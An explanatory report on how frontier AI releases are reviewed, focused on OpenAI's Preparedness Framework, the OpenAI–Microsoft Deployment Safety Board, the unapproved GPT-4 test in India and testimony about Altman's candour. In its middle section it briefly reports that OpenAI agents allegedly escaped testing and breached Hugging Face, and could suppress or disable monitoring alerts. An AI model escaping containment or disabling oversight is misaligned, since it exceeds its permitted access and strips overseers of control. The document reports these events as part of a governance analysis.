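# Who approves the release of frontier AI models, and what the public record shows about their reviews

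## What is a deployment review board, and what can the public see of one?

A deployment review board is a group that examines a new AI model for dangers before its developer makes the model available. Frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, assign this work in different ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff and a Safety and Security Committee of directors. It also set up a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its partner and investor. That board reviews launches "in certain circumstances", according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, signs the main safety findings. The companies themselves, rather than a regulator, created these bodies and positions, wrote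 their rules and chose who serves in them.

Deployment review boards consider release decisions, meaning decisions to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or inside the company. Internal use is included because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own tests and monitoring.

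### How a company prepares a release decision

Staff do most of the work before any committee meets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require, describes the steps in detail. Staff run automated tests whose scores are a proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly, such as how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would make it suspect that the model is dangerous. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the reviewers find the results unclear, they can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts or outside laboratories. The reviewers also weigh how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome.

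Reviewers try to determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the company's policy demands stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two such levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. "Critical" covers new kinds of danger. When OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* explained this to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must meet additional requirements first.

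A safeguard is any measure that makes a capability less likely to lead to harm. The developer may watch for suspicious use, restrict access to customers it has vetted, cut the model off from the internet, or train it to refuse certain requests. Under OpenAI's framework, staff describe these measures in a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could come about, the protection against each route to harm, the evidence that the protection works, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information.

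Once both reports are ready at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates) decides, and the Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the recommendation can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protection.

A sign-off is a named person's or body's recorded approval of a release or of the safety finding behind it. A scientist can approve the finding that tests showed no Critical capability, for example, without agreeing that the company should launch the model. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

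### One committee in three roles

An invented case shows how the roles differ. Larch, a developer with a five-member safety committee, plans to launch a model on Tuesday. Larch's own tests place the model above the threshold for biological weapons. Company policy requires "sufficient" safeguards, which the committee interprets as refusing 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. Hired testers found that the model refused only 94. On the Friday before the launch, all five members conclude that Larch should fix and retest the model, which would take two weeks.

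Suppose first that the committee's job is to recommend. The members send the chief executive a memo. She reads it, judges that 94 is sufficient, and launches on Tuesday, which breaks no rule. The committee influences her through the quality of its argument and the awkwardness of overruling it. That awkwardness depends a good deal on who else will read the memo.

If the committee makes the decision, Larch cannot launch until a majority signs. The chief executive can argue with the members or bring them new evidence. She may be able to replace them if the charter allows it, but she cannot launch the model on her own authority.

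With an overseeing committee, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the committee can order her to delay or reverse that decision. How much the committee can do depends on when she informs the members and how much she tells them. They can delay a launch if they hear about it beforehand. If they first hear at next month's meeting, after the launch, they can only withdraw a model that thousands of people have already used, and they cannot withdraw it at all if Larch has let the public download its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

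The five people, their evidence and their opinion are the same in each case. You can quickly tell the roles apart by what happens when the committee says nothing. If the committee must decide, the launch can't go ahead. The launch stands if the committee only oversees, and if it only advises, the chief executive can proceed unless the rules require her to wait for advice.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gives the Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. But under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The directors therefore depend, at least in part, on the people they oversee for the information they need to decide whether to delay a release.

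### What outsiders can see

Developers almost never publish the minutes of these meetings or the papers that the reviewers read. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The public receives a separate account, which the company may redact or shorten. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a commitment to document why the company considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what might undermine that judgement. The company also promises to publish details of its assessments, but not the full documentation. Outsiders have to piece a review together from other material.

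Charters and policies state who may make recommendations, who decides, and who may reverse a decision. They don't show whether anyone used those powers, and sometimes they don't identify who holds them. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not name the Safety Advisory Group's members. Policies also go out of date. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so any account of the powers in it needs a date.

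A reader can learn the outcome of a review from a system card, including which tests the developer chose to report, what they found and which safeguards accompanied the launch. OpenAI also promises to give its reasoning for the decision. But the developer writes the card for the public, so it may omit a member's dissent or an unanswered question. Coverage is also uneven. OpenAI told the G7 reporting scheme that it "typically" issues cards for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. A model that reviewers stopped will ordinarily have no card, so judging by system cards alone would overstate how often reviewers approve a release.

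Sworn testimony comes closer to the events inside a particular review. A witness who risks punishment for lying can establish what she saw, wrote or heard, and opposing lawyers can test her account. But she had only one vantage point, may be recalling events years later, and answers only what the lawyers ask. A complaint, which is easy to confuse with testimony, is good evidence of what the plaintiff alleges but of little else until a court has tested it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The state makes these claims on "information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI's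 spokesperson replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

Press reports from unnamed sources may be the first sign that a company rushed or overrode a review. Readers cannot judge the sources' positions or motives, so the credibility of these reports depends mostly on documents, independent confirmation or the company's own answer. The Decoder, for instance, noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It also included a response from Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". His response concerns whether the remaining time was enough, which is harder for outsiders to determine than the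 length of a review.

Companies' accounts of their failures deserve more trust than their accounts of their successes, since they have little to gain from inventing failures. According to the Associated Press, the California attorney general cited OpenAI's own report, from early October 2026, that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much the company had to add. But companies choose when to disclose failures and how much to say, so a record that shows few failures may be incomplete. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases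 only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Agreements with regulators and other public bodies can show that a company accepted an obligation, and sometimes that an outside test took place. In August 2024, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and it later reported that government partners had evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models. Such evaluations were still voluntary in 2025, according to The Decoder. The public also cannot tell from the fact that a government test took place how the company's own reviewers interpreted the result.

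OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four firms may fill part of the gap. They give outside assessors access to internal models, data and staff, partly to meet commitments in a voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The first assessments concern models in training and internal use, so they may not reveal how anyone approved a public launch.

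### Four questions to ask of any review

Given how patchy this evidence is, it helps to put the same plain questions to every review.

1. What had to come before it? The rules may require finished tests and a written account of the safeguards, or they may let the review begin while tests are still running. Scope matters here. OpenAI's framework applies where a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address, so some launches fall outside it. It is also worth knowing whether the reviewers examined the version that the company went on to release.

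2. What evidence and how much time did the reviewers have? With a summary and one evening, a committee can check that the summary makes sense. It needs the underlying results, and some days, to find a test that went wrong.

3. How independent were they of the people launching the product? Job titles are a poor guide. Who appoints the reviewers, who can remove them, who pays them and who briefs them are better ones.

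4. Could they say no, and did they? A charter may answer the first half. Only a record of actual decisions can answer the second, and that record should include delays and conditions as well as outright refusals.

These questions concern the depth of scrutiny, meaning how far reviewers test the evidence and reasoning put before them rather than just confirm that a document exists. Approval by itself is weak evidence of a shallow review, because the model may have been safe enough to release. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those it has already tested for earlier ones, and a short review of those deployments could be a good one. Reviewers may also have won their argument before the final vote. If Larch's chief executive had accepted the two-week delay, and the repaired model had then refused 99 requests in 100, the committee would have signed unanimously,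 and an outsider would have seen five approvals with no sign of the earlier disagreement.

A written policy is equally weak evidence of a deep review. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so its strictness depends on what counts as sufficient. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not address how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. A committee could claim to have followed the policy whether it reran the tests or just accepted a slide.

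More demanding paperwork would help, up to a point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. A safety case gives reviewers claims they can challenge one by one, but if a rule only requires the document, a committee can comply by checking that it exists.

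## What was the OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, and were its reviews followed?

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Much of what the public knows about how it worked comes from two disputes. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. The other dispute concerns a later model, probably GPT-4 Turbo, which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent to the board. She has sworn that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers saw no need to do so.

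### What the companies have disclosed

The fullest description comes from a document that Microsoft (2023) wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. It says the two companies had together defined capability thresholds for frontier models, and that a model that crossed one would go to the joint board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Under that wording, a model could need a review when OpenAI first offers it through its own service, or when Microsoft later builds it into a product such as Bing.

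Staff at both companies prepared written "artefacts" for the board, recording how the companies had looked for, measured and tried to reduce a model's risks. Where appropriate, these covered third-party evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The board therefore relied at least partly on documents from the companies whose models it was judging. Microsoft also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do, in the scope of a review. It did not explain whether board members ordered their own tests or read about tests others had run.

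Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the finished product, and at that stage it could add protections that the bare model lacked and test them. A model could in principle pass the DSB's review and still fail as part of Bing.

It is less clear whether the board could stop a release. Microsoft described a "review process", which would fit a purely advisory committee. OpenAI used stronger language, saying that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", as quoted in an August 2024 letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Senator Warren's office, 2024). A body that approves decisions can presumably also reject them. But the statement doesn't specify what happens if Microsoft's members approve a release and OpenAI's do not, or whether a chief executive may overrule the board.

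Warren and Trahan evidently found it unclear too. They asked Altman what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions. They also asked for a flowchart of the whole review process, showing who could veto a release and who could override that veto. A published answer would give outsiders much of the information they still lack.

When Microsoft described the board to the British government, it did not name any members, give the number of seats each company held, or say whether any members also ran the products under review. Outsiders therefore can't judge how independent the board was. Microsoft also did not attach an example of the artefacts the board reviewed, so outsiders can't judge the quality of that evidence either.

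The DSB's name makes it easy to confuse with other bodies. Warren and Trahan called it "OpenAI's safety board", which leaves out Microsoft. In reports about Altman's dismissal in November 2023, "the board" usually means the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are a different group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also separate, and was announced only in December 2023, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The Indian test came before that announcement, so the approval it lacked was the DSB's.

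The DSB continued after the advisory group was formed. OpenAI still described it as a working body in its 2025 report to the G7, which limited the board's reviews to "certain circumstances". It is unclear how often those circumstances arise, or whether the board still meets as of late 2026.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft launched its new Bing, with a built-in chatbot, in February 2023. Soon afterwards, in a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Reporters then looked for earlier signs of trouble. Fortune (2023) described a complaint about Sydney that a user in India had posted on 23 November 2022, though it could not verify the replies that the user attributed to the chatbot.

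Microsoft acknowledged to Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This may well have been accurate about 2020, but it left unclear which model Indian users were talking to two years later. Readers could not determine that from the complaint alone either, because people using a chatbot usually have no way to identify the model behind it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, made the specific allegation about GPT-4 public in June 2024. He had helped organise a group of current and former employees who accused the company of racing recklessly. He told The New York Times that, according to some employees, Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical, noting that this was his only specific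 complaint in the Times article and that Microsoft denied it. That was fair on the evidence then available, because Kokotajlo made the claim under his own name but presented it as something colleagues believed.

Microsoft then changed its account and admitted using an early GPT-4 in India before the model had safety approval, according to a letter Warren and Trahan wrote on 8 August 2024. They attributed the reversal to Kokotajlo's disclosure and to press pressure, and cited The New York Times for both the denial and the retraction. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places Microsoft's confirmation after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, but the letter shows that the company had confirmed it about twenty months earlier.

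Microsoft's admission is the strongest evidence in the Indian case, because the company had denied the same fact and had nothing to gain by conceding it. The admission establishes that the test took place, that the model was an early GPT-4, and that the approval came too late or not at all.

Other details come from The New Yorker's reporting, as Madhyamam summarised it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the breach informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

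Madhyamam also states that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it, which would mean somebody there knew Microsoft was considering it. That person may have been too junior to count as leadership, or OpenAI's leaders may have known about the proposal but not the launch. This matters because Altman's silence at the meeting is telling only if he knew.

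Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. She had left after OpenAI disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people knew it was following reliably.

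Campbell worked at OpenAI when the test took place, but it is unclear from TechCrunch's account whether she dealt with the DSB herself or learned of the lapse from colleagues. Under cross-examination she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her testimony that a review was missing is easier to believe because she played down the danger and conceded a point against the side that called her.

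Her argument about precedent matters because a reader could reasonably ask why a low-risk test needed a committee. Small trials are a sensible way to find faults before they affect millions of people, and Microsoft told the British government that it released Bing Chat in stages for this reason. If every trial needed a full review, companies might run fewer trials and learn less. A threshold is meant to prevent this by exempting models too weak to need review.

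But someone has to apply the threshold, and the people who want to run the trial are poorly suited to do it. They may be right that the risk is small, as Campbell thought it was here, but they would probably feel just as sure about a trial that turned out to be dangerous. If a company lets its product teams skip review when they feel confident, it will learn whether it can trust their judgement only when they get it wrong. Requiring review in an easy case takes little effort and shows whether the procedure works.

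The India launch also raises the question of whether the board's approval was binding, since Microsoft didn't wait for it. Either the two companies did not regard a limited trial as a deployment that needed approval, or they did and Microsoft broke the rule. Campbell and The New Yorker's reporters both treated it as a breach. In either case, Microsoft could launch without approval because it had the model and ran the search engine, so the board's authority depended on each company choosing to wait for its decision.

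Microsoft did not mention this when it described the board to the British government a year later. It said the companies had used the review process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". That could be true, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 thoroughly after Indian users tried an early version and before the public release in March 2023. But someone who read only Microsoft's description would have concluded that the board always reviewed models before users tried them.

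It remains unknown how many people used the model in the test, for how long, what filters Microsoft had put around it, and whether the DSB later examined that version. Without this information, Campbell's view that the risk was low is difficult to check.

### Murati's testimony and GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 May 2026, the day before Campbell appeared, the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition, which is testimony given under oath outside the courtroom. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel, its senior lawyer, and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying were "not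 the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board.

A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No." Harrison Dupré (2026) gave the same account in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Harrison Dupré also reported that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and replied, "Not always."

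Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her. Her knowledge of what the legal department had concluded is less direct because it came through Kwon, and the lawyer's phrase "as you understand it" reflects that. Peters wrote that Altman had lied to Murati. Her reported testimony supports the claim that his statement was false, but it does not establish whether he lied. He might have known that the lawyers had said no such thing, or he might have misread a lawyer's remark or spoken to a different lawyer from the one Kwon had in mind.

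Murati found that Kwon's view differed from Altman's, but the reports do not quote Kwon. He may have told her that the model definitely required a review, or only that his department had never exempted it. An email or written legal opinion from the time would help settle which he said.

The legal question may have been a real one, because GPT-4 Turbo was an updated version of a model the DSB had already reviewed, and the companies' thresholds applied to a model's capabilities. A lawyer could have argued that an update with similar abilities gave the board nothing new to consider, and another could have replied that nobody knows what an update can do until someone tests it. This is conjecture about why the lawyers' opinion mattered, and a real legal question would not excuse misreporting that opinion to the executive responsible for the technology.

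Peters did not name the model, referring only to "a new AI model" and to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The name comes from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who questioned an expert witness the next day. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo contended that Altman had released "ChatGPT-4 Turbo" without a safety review and had falsely told others that no review was required. The second claim matches Murati's story closely enough that Murati and Molo were very probably talking about the same model.

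The first half of Molo's question contradicts Murati, who testified that the model did go through the board. Molo was asking David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, for an opinion on a set of assumed facts, and a lawyer's assumptions are not evidence. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His principle resembles Campbell's and may be right, but it applies here only if the review was skipped. The only sworn account of the episode by a participant is Murati's, and she says that she arranged a review and that it went ahead. The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review therefore relies on Molo's assumption over her testimony.

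Murati's claim had circulated before the trial. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that it had featured heavily in The New Yorker's investigation a month earlier. In the deposition, she made the claim under her own name and under oath, at the risk of prosecution for perjury, but the deposition did not add a second witness.

Murati has interests of her own, since she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But her deposition did not support everything Altman's critics have said. She criticised the directors' decision to fire him, which she said had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she described her complaints about him as "completely management related". In the reported testimony, she did not claim that the model was dangerous or that the Deployment Safety Board examined it badly.

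It is unclear how Altman remembers the conversation. Musk's lawyers used Murati's testimony to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was "a better question for them". OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives are a good reason to be wary of his lawyers' version of events, but they have little bearing on Murati's account of what Altman told her about the legal department. Only Altman, Kwon or the company's records could contradict that account.

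If Murati is right, the DSB received the model because one senior executive doubted what her boss had told her and checked. Had she accepted his word, the DSB might never have known there was anything to review. The companies have not disclosed any way for the DSB to learn of an upcoming release on its own and require a review.

Her testimony contains very little about the review that followed. "Went through the board" could mean a week of hard questions or a short meeting about a summary. The reports do not mention which tests the members saw, how long they had, whether anyone objected, or whether the board attached conditions to its approval.

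## What could OpenAI's directors see of safety reviews before November 2023?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was their main source of information about the company, including its safety reviews. In late 2022, Altman told them that a safety panel had approved some new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that some of the approvals were missing.

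Toner, who researches AI policy at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since November 2018. In November 2023 they and two other directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, and both women left the board. Most public information about what the directors could see of the reviews comes from Toner and McCauley or from journalists who reconstructed the same events.

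### One request for documents

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, on the DeepLearning.AI website, summarizes an excerpt from a 2025 book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to the summary, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

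The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation covers the same episode. Ronan Farrow, its co-author, summarised it in a thread quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. According to Farrow, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model, but Toner requested documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved.

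Hagey reports that the committee approved one feature out of three, and Farrow that the panel had not approved the two most controversial. Both may well be true, but Farrow's wording would also fit a longer list on which the panel had approved everything mild. Altman's assurance would then have been mostly right, whereas in Hagey's version it was mostly wrong. Hagey's "joint safety committee with Microsoft" also matches the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), while Farrow's "a safety panel" could be any group. The word "controversial" suggests that somebody had already objected to the features, but not on what grounds.

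Both versions depend on what Toner found, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Farrow and his co-author obtained internal documents for their investigation, but it is unclear whether these included the approvals.

Before Toner requested the documents, the directors had only a general assurance from Altman and nothing to check it against. With the documents, Toner could look for an approval beside each feature, which takes no technical knowledge and probably not much time. Any of the directors could have done the same. Mira Murati used much the same method for a later model, when she checked with the company's senior lawyer whether Altman's account of the legal advice was accurate.

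An approval may be missing because the panel rejected the feature, in which case Altman told the directors the opposite of what it had decided. Or the panel may still have been considering the feature, and Altman spoke too soon. Or perhaps nobody had sent the feature to the panel, which would be the most worrying for the review process, because the panel cannot object to something it has never seen. Neither version makes clear which of these Toner found, whether the panel approved the features later, or whether OpenAI launched any of them without approval.

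To the panel's credit, its records were specific enough to contradict the chief executive, and they suggest that it did not approve everything automatically. But Toner's request checked only whether approvals existed. Even if she had found all three in order, she would not have known whether the panel had spent five minutes or a week on each feature.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Altman knew that his assurance was wrong. He may have repeated a subordinate's mistake. Toner has said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, and some of those explanations may have been true. She and the other directors objected to the pattern across incidents.

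### What reached the directors, and how

Toner gave her first long account in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, May 2024). She said that OpenAI had a "small number of formal safety processes" and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about them on multiple occasions. This made it basically impossible, she said, for the board to know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. She was probably referring in part to the GPT-4 features, although she did not mention them in the interview.

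Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said that nobody told the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Two other former directors have supported her account under oath. McCauley testified in May 2026 that the board did not hear about the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time, testified that it "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but Toner had given the same account two years earlier.

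This is good evidence that Altman launched an important product without telling his directors, but weak evidence about whether anyone had reviewed ChatGPT for safety. Directors do not usually approve individual products, and the reported testimony does not mention a rule that required Altman to notify them. But if the directors could be unaware of the launch of ChatGPT, they could easily fail to learn that someone had skipped a safety review.

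That is roughly what happened with Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. McCauley heard about it informally, and in Hagey's account, too, Altman did not mention it to the board.

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host from outside the company, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he asked OpenAI whether there was a safety review he could join. He then joined the "Red Team", whose members looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. Labenz noticed that the directors had not tried GPT-4 themselves before its early release and did not know about its jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. That was one tester's impression, and it doesn't mean that anyone had refused the directors access, since they may not have asked. Even an afternoon using the model would have given a director some information that did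 not come from Altman.

In a deposition that the jury watched on video, McCauley said OpenAI's structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Piedmont Exedra reports that she listed three "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

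The board got better information in October 2023, when two executives began to describe their experiences with Altman. Toner, who did not name them, told the TED podcast that they sent screenshots and other documentation of him lying and being manipulative. Hagey reports that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, documented Altman's conduct along with Toner. Murati later told The New Yorker that she had shared what she was seeing with the board and stood by it. It is not clear that any of this material concerned safety reviews. The directors got it because colleagues volunteered it, after years in which, according to Toner, executives had not felt comfortable speaking.

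### "Somewhat less slapdash"

Toner's testimony also gives a rare description of how the reviewers worked. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported from the video deposition that Toner thought making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the methods of OpenAI's "safety board" became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

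The safety board was very probably the DSB, since OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group only after Toner had left. Her phrase implies that the early reviews were careless and that the later ones were better, though not yet good. But the reporter quotes only a fragment of her words within a paraphrase, without dates or examples. "Slapdash" could refer to missing paperwork, rushed meetings or poor tests. If it refers to the tests, her remark about alchemy is a partial excuse, because even a diligent committee can't apply an established method if none exists.

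It is also unclear how Toner knew this. In 2024 she said that the board had been unable to judge how well the company's safety processes worked, yet here she judges one of them. The two statements can both be true, since she had seen at least some of the panel's documents and could have noticed them getting tidier. But then her statement would be evidence only about the paperwork. Lopatto's report does not indicate whether Toner ever attended a review or spoke to the people who ran the tests.

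### What WilmerHale found

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events behind Altman's removal. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the previous board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that a breakdown in trust between the previous directors and Altman led to his dismissal, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

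WilmerHale also criticised the directors for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond to their concerns. If they never formally asked him about the features' missing approvals, there may be no record from the time of how he would have answered. Toner says the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected it.

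The finding about product safety concerns the directors' motive, so it does not contradict Toner. They could have thought GPT-4 safe and still lost confidence in a chief executive who told them about approvals that did not exist. Toner has never claimed that a dangerous model prompted the firing. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reported that Toner disputed speculation that a technological advance had frightened the board. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' November 2023 public statement about Altman's candour accurately recounted their reasons. The law firm and the former directors therefore largely agree on why the board acted.

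OpenAI's summary of the findings does not address the separate question of whether Altman had misinformed the directors about safety reviews. It also does not mention the GPT-4 features or the DSB. WilmerHale may well have examined both, given how many documents it read, but OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The committee that issued the summary declared its full confidence in Altman at the same time.

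The argument became public that May, when Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Four days later Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, and Larry Summers, another member, replied in the same magazine. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), they wrote that WilmerHale had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement." OpenAI had made a slightly different claim in its summary, that safety concerns did not motivate the directors. A director could accept both claims and still think that Altman had misdescribed a review.

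### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Safety reviews came into the case indirectly, as evidence about whether OpenAI still served its mission and whether people could believe Altman.

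Much of the cross-examination was about Altman's credibility. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. Axios reported that he also told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers concern his character and neither confirm nor rebut Toner's account of the GPT-4 features. Testing that account would have required asking Altman which approvals he thought existed and who had told him so.

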